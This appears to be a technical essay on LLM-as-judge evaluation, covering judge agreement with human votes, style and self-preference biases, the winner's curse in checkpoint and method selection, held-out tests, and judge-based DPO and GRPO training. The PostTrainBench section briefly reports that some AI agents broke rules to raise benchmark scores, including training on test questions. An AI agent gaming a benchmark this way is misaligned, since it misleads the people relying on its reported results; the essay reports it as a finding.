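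*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of this kind. It used 48 judges to score answers from 63 systems to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, then compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Ten language models, each used in four ways, made up 40 of the judges, and the other eight were reward models. The best result was a τ of 0.83, from Qwen2.5-72B rating answers on a scale from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, the same as GPT-4o.

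The judges that did best on RewardBench, a test of individual verdicts, were not always the best at ranking systems. Gera and colleagues point out that the two tests used slightly different judging prompts and that developers may have tuned their reward models to RewardBench, so the comparison is imperfect.

They call a judge's unfair preference for or against a particular system "system bias". They also found that some judges are "decisive", meaning they exaggerate the difference between strong and weak systems. If people prefer one system's answers in 60% of comparisons, a decisive judge might prefer them in 80%. The judge still ranks the two systems correctly, but a developer who relies on the 80% figure will overestimate how much of an improvement users will notice.

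### Judges available in 2026

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both kinds of agreement on the same data. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons from 2025, covering nine models, in which the voter had chosen a winner. Five judges assessed each comparison in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The human votes clearly separated 23 pairs of models. The last column of the table shows how many of those 23 pairs the judge also clearly separated, and in how many of these it picked the same winner as the human votes.

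| Judge | κ with single votes | τ with the human ranking | Same winner as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

The κ values are low partly because no voter in the sample chose a tie, so every tie from a judge counts as a disagreement. When they chose a winner, Flash-Lite matched about 70% of votes and Luna about 54%, assuming the votes were split evenly between the two positions. GPT-4 did better in Zheng and colleagues' 2023 tests, but those tests included much weaker models, which made the answers easier to tell apart.

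Flash-Lite and Haiku still ranked the nine models almost as people did, reversing only two of the 36 pairs. Luna reversed 15. It ran with reasoning turned off, so its result may be little evidence of how well it would judge with reasoning on. The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they didn't test this.

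Repeating the comparison with a judge from another company gave limited reassurance. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong. Pairing either of them with Luna removed most of Luna's mistakes, but gave a conclusion for only eight pairs. Without human votes, a developer could not tell whether two judges that agreed were both right or both wrong.

More verdicts didn't make the weaker judges reliable. Han and Kim repeatedly drew samples from each judge's verdicts and checked how often each sample favoured the model that people preferred. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, samples of 25 verdicts reliably favoured that model on 22 of the 23 pairs. Opus failed on eight pairs and Luna on 16 even at the largest sample sizes, up to 100 verdicts. One would expect this from judges with system bias, like judge Y above, though some of these pairs may just have been too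 close for a sample of that size to separate.

A judge's biases were also hard to predict from the company that made it. Compared with voters, Opus favoured Anthropic's models and Flash-Lite favoured Google's. But Haiku scored Anthropic's models lower than voters did, and Luna favoured Anthropic's far more than Opus did. Opus and Sonnet both placed Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine models, while voters placed it seventh.

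### How far people agree with one another

No judge could match every vote, because people disagree about the same answers. A judge's agreement with people is therefore best compared with people's agreement with one another, and the result varies widely by task.

Language-model judges agree well with people when the criteria are clear. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a language model checked whether answers broke a specific rule about undesirable behaviour. The model agreed with people 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and people agreed with one another 88.9% (κ = 0.76). In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled proposed laws for features such as validity. The judges' κ with the combined expert labels was between 0.77 and 0.84, within the range of agreement between pairs of experts.

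Agreement is lower on questions of taste or professional judgment. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same five LLM judges and three people assessed the same answers to cultural questions on several criteria. On task quality, the judges' agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with one another. On two criteria that were more subjective, it was only 58% and 66% as high. For marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that LLM judges' rankings typically had a Spearman correlation of 0.35 or less with those of human panels.

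Model judges can agree with one another without agreeing closely with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three models rated legal reasoning about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with one another much more than the people did. Krippendorff's α, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.41 for the models and 0.09 for the people. Yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33). Although the people disagreed about single answers, all three put the three experimental settings in the same order, so such a panel can still produce a usable ranking.

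*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes, more optimistically, that well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another, even in subjective areas. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers make the comparison. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns that judges have an advantage when they are compared with a majority vote but people are compared only with one another, because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's answer.

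For example, suppose three people each give the right yes-or-no answer 80% of the time, independently. Any two of them agree 68% of the time. Their majority is right about 90% of the time, so a judge that is also 80% accurate agrees with the majority 74% of the time, which makes it appear six points better than a person with the same accuracy.

A high correlation can also hide errors in a judge's scores. *EuroExec* (2026), a test on business decisions, found that DeepSeek v4-Pro's scores correlated more strongly with people's scores than people's scores did with one another. But the judge scored the best models too high and the worst too low, which strengthened the correlation without making the scores more accurate. This is close to what Gera and colleagues call decisiveness, and comparing the judge's average scores directly with people's would reveal it.

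### Crowd votes and correct answers

Each Chatbot Arena comparison has only one person's vote. Han and Kim looked at the comparisons in which the judges Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all chose a winner. All three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of these, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Either the judges share biases or some voters chose answers that most people would have rejected, and one vote per comparison isn't enough to tell which.

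A September 2026 analysis by Arena found similar figures, with judges preferring their own answers 70% more often than people do. Han and Kim report that when all 12 judges in the analysis chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Averaging many votes removes much of the randomness, so the ranking of models is a better target than any single vote. But averaging can't remove a preference that most voters share, such as a liking for neat formatting.

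A ranking from votes also depends on which models are compared with each other. Xu and colleagues took 55,000 public Arena votes, all cast by people, and ranked models using only their matches against one fixed opponent, as reference-based benchmarks do. They tried ten common models as the opponent, and the correlation with the official Arena ranking was below 0.6 each time. Noise probably accounts for part of the difference, because the votes were spread over 64 models and many pairs had few votes.

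Critics have also argued that Arena gave a few large companies privileged access, which would make it easier for them to tune models to its users. Arena defends the platform's integrity and says it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them.

The other option is to check the judge against tests that have correct answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* introduced SOS-Bench for this purpose. It combines 19 existing benchmarks, totalling 152,380 test items, and reports separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. These scores stand in for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, respectively. The match is loose, since a model can know the truth and still say something false.

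The paper first compares existing benchmarks on eight strong models. Arena-Hard's scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's, which come from human votes, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench's and 0.40 with HELM's, two sets of tests with known answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. The human votes correlated at 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM, so Arena-Hard's judge agreed less with the known-answer tests than people did. With only eight models, however, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. The paper's claim that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures is therefore stronger than these figures support.

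In the experiments on style, four judges gave an overall preference on Arena-Hard answers and separate preferences for five qualities. Across models, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style determined the overall preference, because a judge that likes an answer for other reasons may also rate its style highly.

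To test the effect directly, they altered one model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A wrong fact lowered the score far less than an annoying tone did. The changes were not equally large, since the sarcasm affected every sentence and the error only one, and many people would also reject an obnoxious answer. But acting on a wrong fact may harm a user more than putting up with sarcasm, and a developer who sees only the overall score would not learn about the error.

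SOS-Bench also shows that a model's judge score can rise while its world knowledge falls. After DPO training on top of a dataset called Magpie, a model's Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8 and its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9, but its world knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. With two other datasets, the Arena-Hard score also rose and knowledge fell slightly, while safety changed little. The higher judge score did reflect an improvement in the Magpie model, but it didn't reflect the loss of knowledge. A developer who also cares about knowledge needs to measure it separately, because even a judge that agreed perfectly with voters would not be a test of factual knowledge.

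### Tuning the judge on a small sample

A developer who finds that a judge disagrees with people will usually try to improve its prompt. If the developer tries many prompts on a few labelled answers and keeps the best, the measured agreement will be too high. For example, if 20 prompts each match people half the time and their verdicts are independent, the most likely top score on the same 15 answers is 11, or 73%, by luck alone.

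Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a real case in which an automatic loop revised a judge's prompt to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of code quality closer to those of senior engineers. On the 15 code directories used for tuning, the judge gave exactly the same rating as people in 80% of cases. With the same prompt, it gave exact matches on 51.9% of the full suite of 54. If the full suite included the 15 tuning directories, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

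Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. People rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated to those ratings labelled the other 39, so the judge's results outside the human-rated set partly measure its agreement with another model. The human-rated sample was also so small that 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

Most attempts to improve the prompt did not help. With tighter definitions, rules for known kinds of bug or extra verification steps, the judge matched 23 to 25 of the 54 directories, compared with 25 for the original prompt. Telling it to write its reasons before its score raised the number to 28. Wahi treats this as the one successful change, but the gain of three directories could be chance.

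An earlier version of the loop selected a broken prompt because it reduced the mean error from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop had replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder, after which the judge stopped giving ratings in the expected format and the software filled in a 3 for everything. The error fell because people's ratings were closer to 3 on average than the original judge's frequent 4s and 5s. Checking κ as well would have caught this, since a judge that always gives the same rating agrees with people no more than chance predicts and has a κ of 0.

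The usual protection is to set aside some human-labelled answers before tuning starts and use them only for the final check. The set has to be large enough to give a reliable result. In some of Wahi's other suites, it held only four to eight cases, so a single case could change the result by 12 to 25 percentage points.

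## Selecting checkpoints, settings and methods by their rank

Developers choose between versions of a model much as Wahi's loop chose between judge prompts. They score many candidates on the same test and keep the best. The winner's score is usually too high, because part of it is luck.

A developer trains several variants of a model, changing the data, the learning rate or the training method each time, and ranks them with a bencher. The variant with the highest win rate becomes the starting point for the next round. The developer stops when the win rate no longer rises, or when time or money runs out.

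The same choice comes up within a single training run. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) evaluated their 8B model every 100 steps during its last training stage. They released the checkpoint that did best on MATH, a set of competition problems, and IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers obey explicit instructions. Some of their runs scored higher on IFEval or on school maths problems but tended to do worse elsewhere, so a developer who looked at only one of those tests could have released a less balanced model.

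### Choosing a method by its win rate

Researchers use the same loop to choose between training methods. Zephyr, an open chat model from 2023, was trained with supervised fine-tuning on a public set of conversations, then preference optimisation on a public set of compared answers. Later papers copied this pipeline. Lambert and colleagues note that Zephyr did well on chat evaluations such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but lagged in maths and in following precise instructions.

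In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used Zephyr's pipeline for some experiments and already fine-tuned models for the rest. Their method, SimPO, is a variant of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the better answer above the worse one by a set margin. They compared it with eight other methods and tuned the settings of each. For SimPO they list four learning rates, two values of one setting and six of another, which makes 48 combinations, compared with 12 for DPO. They write that the learning rate "greatly influences the benchmark performance", which suggests that benchmark scores guided the search. They also tried five decoding temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its words, before fixing one for their Llama models.

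The table shows some of their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GSM8K consists of school maths problems with known answers.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.0 | 22.3 | 68.7 |
| CPO | 28.9 | 28.8 | 67.4 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 26.4 | 57.0 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 32.6 | 49.8 |
| R-DPO | 41.1 | 33.1 | 43.9 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 33.8 | 50.7 |

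Of the nine methods, the three with the highest AlpacaEval scores had the three lowest maths scores. A developer who selected by AlpacaEval alone would have picked SimPO without noticing that the model now solved 51% of the maths problems instead of 69%. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 52 to 61, and its MMLU score fell by only 1.4 points. Meng and colleagues suggest that the maths loss may come from the training data, the settings or a mismatch in prompt format, so raising the win rate doesn't necessarily cause it.

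The winning method can also depend on the benchmark. When the starting model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, CPO came first of the nine methods on Arena-Hard, with 22.6%, and eighth on length-corrected AlpacaEval, with 23.8%. Its answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's on both benchmarks, and the Arena-Hard scores had no length correction, so length probably explains much of the difference. (CPO's lead over SimPO on Arena-Hard was also within the margin of error.)

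Meng and colleagues' strongest model, built from Gemma-2-9B using SimPO, won 72.4% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval after length correction, compared with 55.0% for a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the responses, it ranked 25th, and no other model with fewer than 10 billion parameters ranked higher. The model it started from ranked 36th, so the votes confirmed that SimPO had improved it, but AlpacaEval greatly overstated its standing among other models.

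### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a developer scores 20 checkpoints on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. If a checkpoint really wins half of its comparisons, its measured win rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 805), or 1.76 percentage points. Suppose also that the true win rates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed.

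Let q be the standard deviation of the true win rates and e the standard error. The measured win rates then have a standard deviation of

√(q² + e²) = √(1² + 1.76²) ≈ 2.02

The highest of 20 values from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore appears 1.87 × 2.02, or about 3.8 points, better than the average checkpoint. But quality accounts for only part of the variance in the scores:

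q² / (q² + e²) = 1 / 4.10 ≈ 0.24

The winner's true lead is on average the same fraction of its measured lead, 0.24 × 3.8, or about 0.9 points. The other 2.9 points are luck and would disappear if the developer scored the same checkpoint on new prompts. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The checkpoint with the highest measured win rate is still better, on average, than one picked at random. But a developer who could see the true win rates would gain 1.9 points, and about 15% of the time the selected checkpoint is worse than the average one.

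The inflated score can also lead a team to release a worse model. Suppose extensive testing has shown that the model already in use is 2 points better than the average new checkpoint. The winning checkpoint will typically appear to be 1.8 points better than the current model when it is actually 1.1 points worse.

Testing more candidates increases both the true lead and the inflation:

| Checkpoints scored | Winner's measured lead over the average | Winner's true lead | True lead of the best checkpoint |
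|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Assuming independent errors is again pessimistic, because all the checkpoints answer the same prompts and shared errors don't affect their order. The part of the error that differs between checkpoints has a standard deviation of e × √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between two checkpoints' errors. If r is 0.8, the relevant error falls from 1.76 to 0.79 points, so the winner appears to be 2.4 points above the average and is actually 1.5 above. The shared error may still make all 20 win rates too high or too low.

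Using more prompts also reduces the error. If the errors are independent, then with four times as many prompts the winner would appear to be 2.5 points above the average and actually be 1.4 points above it.

But extra prompts can't remove a systematic bias in the judge. Suppose the judge's stylistic bias raises or lowers each checkpoint's win rate by an amount unrelated to quality, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Even with unlimited prompts, the top-ranked checkpoint would appear to be 2.6 points above average when it was really only 1.3 points above. Scoring it again on new prompts would still give 2.6, because the bias would be the same. Apart from this bias, judges also have difficulty ordering models of similar quality.

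### Repeating the search

When a developer repeats the loop on the same prompts, the best score can keep rising by chance. Suppose the developer tests 20 variants in each of ten rounds, and all 200 truly win half of their comparisons. If the errors are independent, the highest score after the last round will be about 4.8 points too high on average, and a chart of the best score after each round would look like steady progress.

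A developer can also adapt its decisions to the prompts without training on them. For example, a team that reads the comparisons its model lost may add training data on those subjects, which raises the score on these 805 prompts more than it helps with other questions.

Different research teams reuse the same prompts too. *SimPER* (2025), which introduces another preference-optimisation method, took its search strategy and AlpacaEval decoding settings from SimPO. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) also tested its methods on AlpacaEval 2.0. Shared settings make results easier to compare, but if researchers mainly publish and build on the methods that win on these prompts, the field repeats the same cycle of testing and selection as a single developer.

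A method with more settings to try is also more likely to get a high score by chance. AlpacaEval's standard error in Meng and colleagues' experiments was 0.7 to 1.4 points. If the standard error is 1.3 points and the errors are independent, the best of 48 equally good settings would score about 0.8 points higher than the best of 12. That difference could explain only a small part of SimPO's lead over DPO, which was 3.8 to 6.4 points in the four experimental setups. It would matter more for the two-point gains that Xu and colleagues found to be typical of recent papers. *SimPER* has no settings to tune beyond the learning rate, so it had 4 candidates to SimPO's 48, and chance may have given SimPO an advantage of as much as 1.6 points.

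Random variation between training runs is another source of luck, and it matters more when choosing a setting or method than when choosing a checkpoint. Two runs with identical settings produce different models because each uses a random seed to determine things such as the order of the data. A developer who releases a checkpoint from a lucky run keeps the benefit, but one who attributes the result to the learning rate and reuses that rate for the next model may gain nothing.

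*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an idea of the size of this effect. The institute ran one stage of training twice with different seeds and merged the two models. The merged model's maths score was 2.9 points higher than the first run's and 1.6 points higher than the second's, so the two runs differed by 1.3 points. On one maths benchmark, they differed by about 3 points. The institute kept the merged model, which avoided having to choose between the two seeds. Merging didn't bring similar gains for its smaller model.

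### Keeping some tests unseen

The usual protection, as when tuning a judge's prompt, is to hold some tests back. Lambert and colleagues did this when they built Tülu 3, a family of open models. They chose data, training methods and settings using a set of development tests that included AlpacaEval 2.0. They kept a second set unseen, and did not look at any scores on it while developing the models. Each unseen test measured a skill that the development tests also covered, but its designers created its format independently.

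AlpacaEval's unseen counterpart was HREF, a new benchmark with prompts and reference answers written by people. HREF uses a different judge and a different reference system, so a model can't do well on it just by matching the preferences of AlpacaEval's judge. HREF's verdicts agreed with the majority of human raters 69.4% of the time, which Lambert and colleagues describe as comparable to the 67% agreement among people.

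The two benchmarks ranked Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 in opposite orders, although both started from the same base models:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 (development) | HREF (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.2 | 38.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 49.8 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 33.4 | 45.6 |

Lambert and colleagues suggest that the ranking reversed because the benchmarks contain different mixes of tasks. Overfitting to AlpacaEval is another possible explanation. HREF may also have favoured Llama, because its judge was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, one of the models in the table, and its reference system was the largest model in the same family. The reversal shows that the choice of benchmark matters a great deal, but it doesn't show which ranking is closer to what people would prefer.

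The evidence of overfitting is clearer for IFEval, which Lambert and colleagues used during development. They also wrote an unseen version with similar prompts but different instructions, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on the original and 24.3 on the new version, but this gap could be misleading because the new instructions may simply be harder. Removing some of the training data was a better test. Without the synthetic data generated from invented personas, an earlier version of the model fell from 72.8 to 53.6 on the original test but rose slightly on the new one, from 17.6 to 18.0, so the data had no visible benefit on the unseen instructions.

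Maths showed a similar pattern. After DPO, the 8B model's MATH score rose from 31.5 to 42.0, while its score on an unseen maths test rose only from 32.3 to 33.0. Lambert and colleagues think formatting is the main cause. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the model kept using it even when not asked to. This interfered with its reasoning and with the program that extracted its answers.

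Most of their decisions carried over to the unseen tests. From supervised fine-tuning to the final 8B model, the average development score rose from 64.9 to 68.8 and the average unseen score from 29.9 to 32.4. Coding was an exception. Lambert and colleagues write that later training stages improved performance on the unseen coding test. This is true of the 70B model, but the 8B model's score fell from 11.5 to 7.4. The 8B model's development score for safety also fell, from 93.1 to 85.5, and they had no unseen test for safety.

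Later open models have kept parts of this approach. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a fully documented training run for a small model, reports development and held-out benchmarks separately, using the suite from an earlier Allen Institute model. *Olmo 3* describes five rounds of choosing a data mix, during which the average score on its development suite rose from 49.7 in the first round to 53.1 in the fifth. It also reports that the average score after fine-tuning, for models trained on some of these mixes, rose from 35.2 to 37.3, so at least some of the gain remained. Both examples concern base models and mostly use tests with known answers, so they are weaker precedents for holding back a judge-based benchmark, as Tülu 3 did with HREF.

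A test is unseen only if its questions are also missing from the training data. Olmo 3 found complete test or validation sets inside public datasets planned for training. After the matching text was removed, scores on several benchmarks fell substantially, although the score on GSM8K improved. An unseen test also becomes a development test once a developer changes the recipe in response to its result.

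### Selecting by human votes

Selection inflates the top score even when people do the judging. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happened on Chatbot Arena, which let companies test unreleased models under hidden names and publish only the results they wanted. Between January and March 2025, the researchers tracked 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

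One paper simulated how much a company could gain by testing many variants and publishing only the best. It reports a gain of about 50 rating points for 20 variants but about 100 points for 10, which is hard to reconcile. If the scores were normally distributed, the first result would require a standard deviation of 27 points and the second 65 points.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation uses an arbitrary spread of scores, which determines its result. LMArena itself estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new users vote. Luck alone would produce roughly this gain, because with 3,000 votes for each variant, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would appear about 14 points too high.

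Variants also differ in how much voters like them, and this part of the gain remains as new votes come in. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that testing several variants is unfair if only some companies know they can do it, since a company with weaker models on average could then outrank a stronger one that submitted a single model. LMArena says any company may test as many variants as the platform can handle.

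Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly points out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a company that published only the higher rating would still benefit from it. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a difference that is harder to explain by chance.

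LMArena has since planned a partial remedy. If a company tests more than ten models in parallel before a release, LMArena will mark the published score "provisional" until the released model has received 2,000 new votes. This would remove most of the luck, but it would keep any advantage from choosing the variant that best suits voters' tastes.

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, the model that people voted on was not the one they could download. The experimental version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that the experimental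 model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Maverick it submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. But Meta had not said that the result didn't apply to the free version. When the unmodified Maverick joined the leaderboard, it ranked below competitors that were already months old, according to Neowin.

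It isn't clear how much of this came from selection. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's 27 private variants, so they could not tell whether Meta had entered the best one. The style may have come mostly from training the model to please voters.

### Agents that tune toward a named benchmark

AI agents can now run the whole selection loop themselves. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on a single H100 graphics processor. The agents were given no starter code or training data, but they had internet access and could use any training method. The study paired each of four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations. Two of the benchmarks, one for creative writing (taken from Arena-Hard) and one for health advice, used GPT-5-mini as a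 judge.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent began training on about 203,000 examples, but training timed out after almost six hours. It then trained on 20,000 examples, and the resulting model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. A final attempt with 30,000 examples reached 37.3%, and the agent submitted that model.

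The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across the benchmarks. The untrained base models averaged 7.5%, or 18.1% when they saw a few worked examples first, and the official fine-tuned versions averaged 51.1%. Three more agents scored between 20% and 22%, with standard deviations of 1 to 2 points across repeated runs, so the order of the top four is uncertain. The best score had risen from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months, and the stronger agents now available may well do better.

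Agents sometimes beat the official models on a narrow target. On BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, an agent raised Gemma-3-4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's own fine-tuned version. Another agent-trained model reached 91%, against 84% for the official one. A BFCL ranking would place the agent's Gemma model above Google's, although Rank and colleagues point out that Google was building a general assistant, while the agent optimised only for BFCL and produced a more specialised model.

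Their third example is less convincing. An agent-trained Gemma scored 33% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the official version scored 31%. Rank and colleagues call this a substantial gain. But with 448 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the agent's result was the best of dozens of runs, so the winner's curse could easily account for the difference.

Some agents also broke the rules to raise their scores, for example by training on the test questions.

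The agents did far worse on creative writing than on function calling. None averaged much more than 10% on writing, compared with 70.2% for the official models. This may be partly because almost all the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning, and the few that used reinforcement learning rewarded only answers that a program could check. The low writing scores are therefore little evidence of how far an agent could raise a judge's score by training on the judge's verdicts.

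## Using the judge's verdicts as the training signal

A developer can use a judge's verdicts to update a model's weights by training on the best answers, training on labelled pairs, or scoring every answer during reinforcement learning.

### Keeping the best of n answers

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to one prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) points out that this alone doesn't change the model's weights. In rejection sampling, the developer goes on to fine-tune the model on the kept answers, which does change them.

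Choosing the best of n answers makes any particular answer at most n times as likely. If the model writes a certain kind of answer once in a thousand attempts, best-of-16 will return it at most 1.6% of the time, however highly the judge ranks it. This limits how much one round can change the model's behaviour, but a developer can repeat the process with each new model.

Tied scores make this selection less effective. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that used only about 20 different scores, so the choice between its top answers was often random. In a test on 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where one was better. When it compared those answers directly, it chose one 97.9% of the time and reached 78.5% accuracy.

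A cheaper remedy is the probability-weighted average that Gao and colleagues used for pointwise scoring. With p(x) as the judge's probability for score x, this expected score is

s = Σ x × p(x)

Suppose the judge puts 55% probability on a score of 7 and 45% on 8 for one answer, and 55% on 7 and 45% on 6 for another. The likeliest score is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.45 and 6.55. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the expected score consistently did better than the likeliest one. The advantage shrinks when the judge reasons before scoring, because it tends to put nearly all the probability on one number. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scoring from the probabilities usually works better.

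### Labelling pairs for DPO

A judge can also supply the labelled pairs that DPO needs. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts and used a reward model to score them. For each prompt, they took the top-scoring answer as the preferred one and drew the rejected one at random from the ranking.

For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the DPO loss is

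loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))])

where π is the probability that the current policy gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and σ is the logistic function from the length correction. Each log ratio measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, and β sets how strongly a given lead counts.

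Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β = 0.1 and the preferred answer becomes e² (about 7) times as probable while the rejected one becomes e³ (about 20) times less probable, the lead is 5 and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer became e² times *less* probable and the rejected one e⁷ times less. DPO can therefore lower its loss while moving probability to answers that the judge never saw.

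The loss uses only which of the two answers the judge preferred, so a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. A mistaken label also initially pushes the policy as hard as a correct one. Random mistakes partly cancel over thousands of pairs, but a consistent bias towards longer answers trains the policy to write them.

### Scoring answers during reinforcement learning

DPO can use a fixed set of answers, whereas reinforcement learning has the judge score new ones as the policy changes. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common method. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the judge gives each a reward r. The algorithm then calculates how far each reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations:

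advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The table works this out for eight answers, with invented scores on a scale from 0 to 9.

| Answer | Likeliest score | Expected score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7.4 | +1.00 |
| B | 7 | 7.2 | +0.69 |
| C | 7 | 7.1 | +0.54 |
| D | 7 | 7.0 | +0.39 |
| E | 7 | 6.9 | +0.23 |
| F | 7 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| G | 6 | 6.4 | −0.54 |
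| H | 5 | 5.2 | −2.39 |

The expected scores have a mean of 6.75 and a standard deviation of 0.65. The update makes answers A to F more probable and G and H less probable, and H has the largest effect. If the developer had used the most likely scores instead, answers A to F would all have had an advantage of 0.54, and the policy would have learned nothing about which of them was best.

Every token in an answer normally receives that answer's advantage. If an answer is good overall but contains a false sentence, the update reinforces that sentence along with the rest.

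Small biases in the raw scores can also have a large effect on the advantages. Suppose the judge added 0.3 to A's score because A was long. Without that bonus, A's advantage would have been 0.63, and B would have come first. The effect is greater when the answers are nearly equal. If seven answers score 7.0 and one scores 7.1 because the judge gives extra credit for its headings, that answer's advantage is 2.65. A five-point gap would give the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap.

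The training objective combines the advantages with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average of (probability ratio × advantage) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The probability ratio is a token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. The algorithm clips this ratio so that one batch of answers gives little incentive for a large change to the policy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used limits of 0.8 and 1.3 when they trained judges with GRPO.

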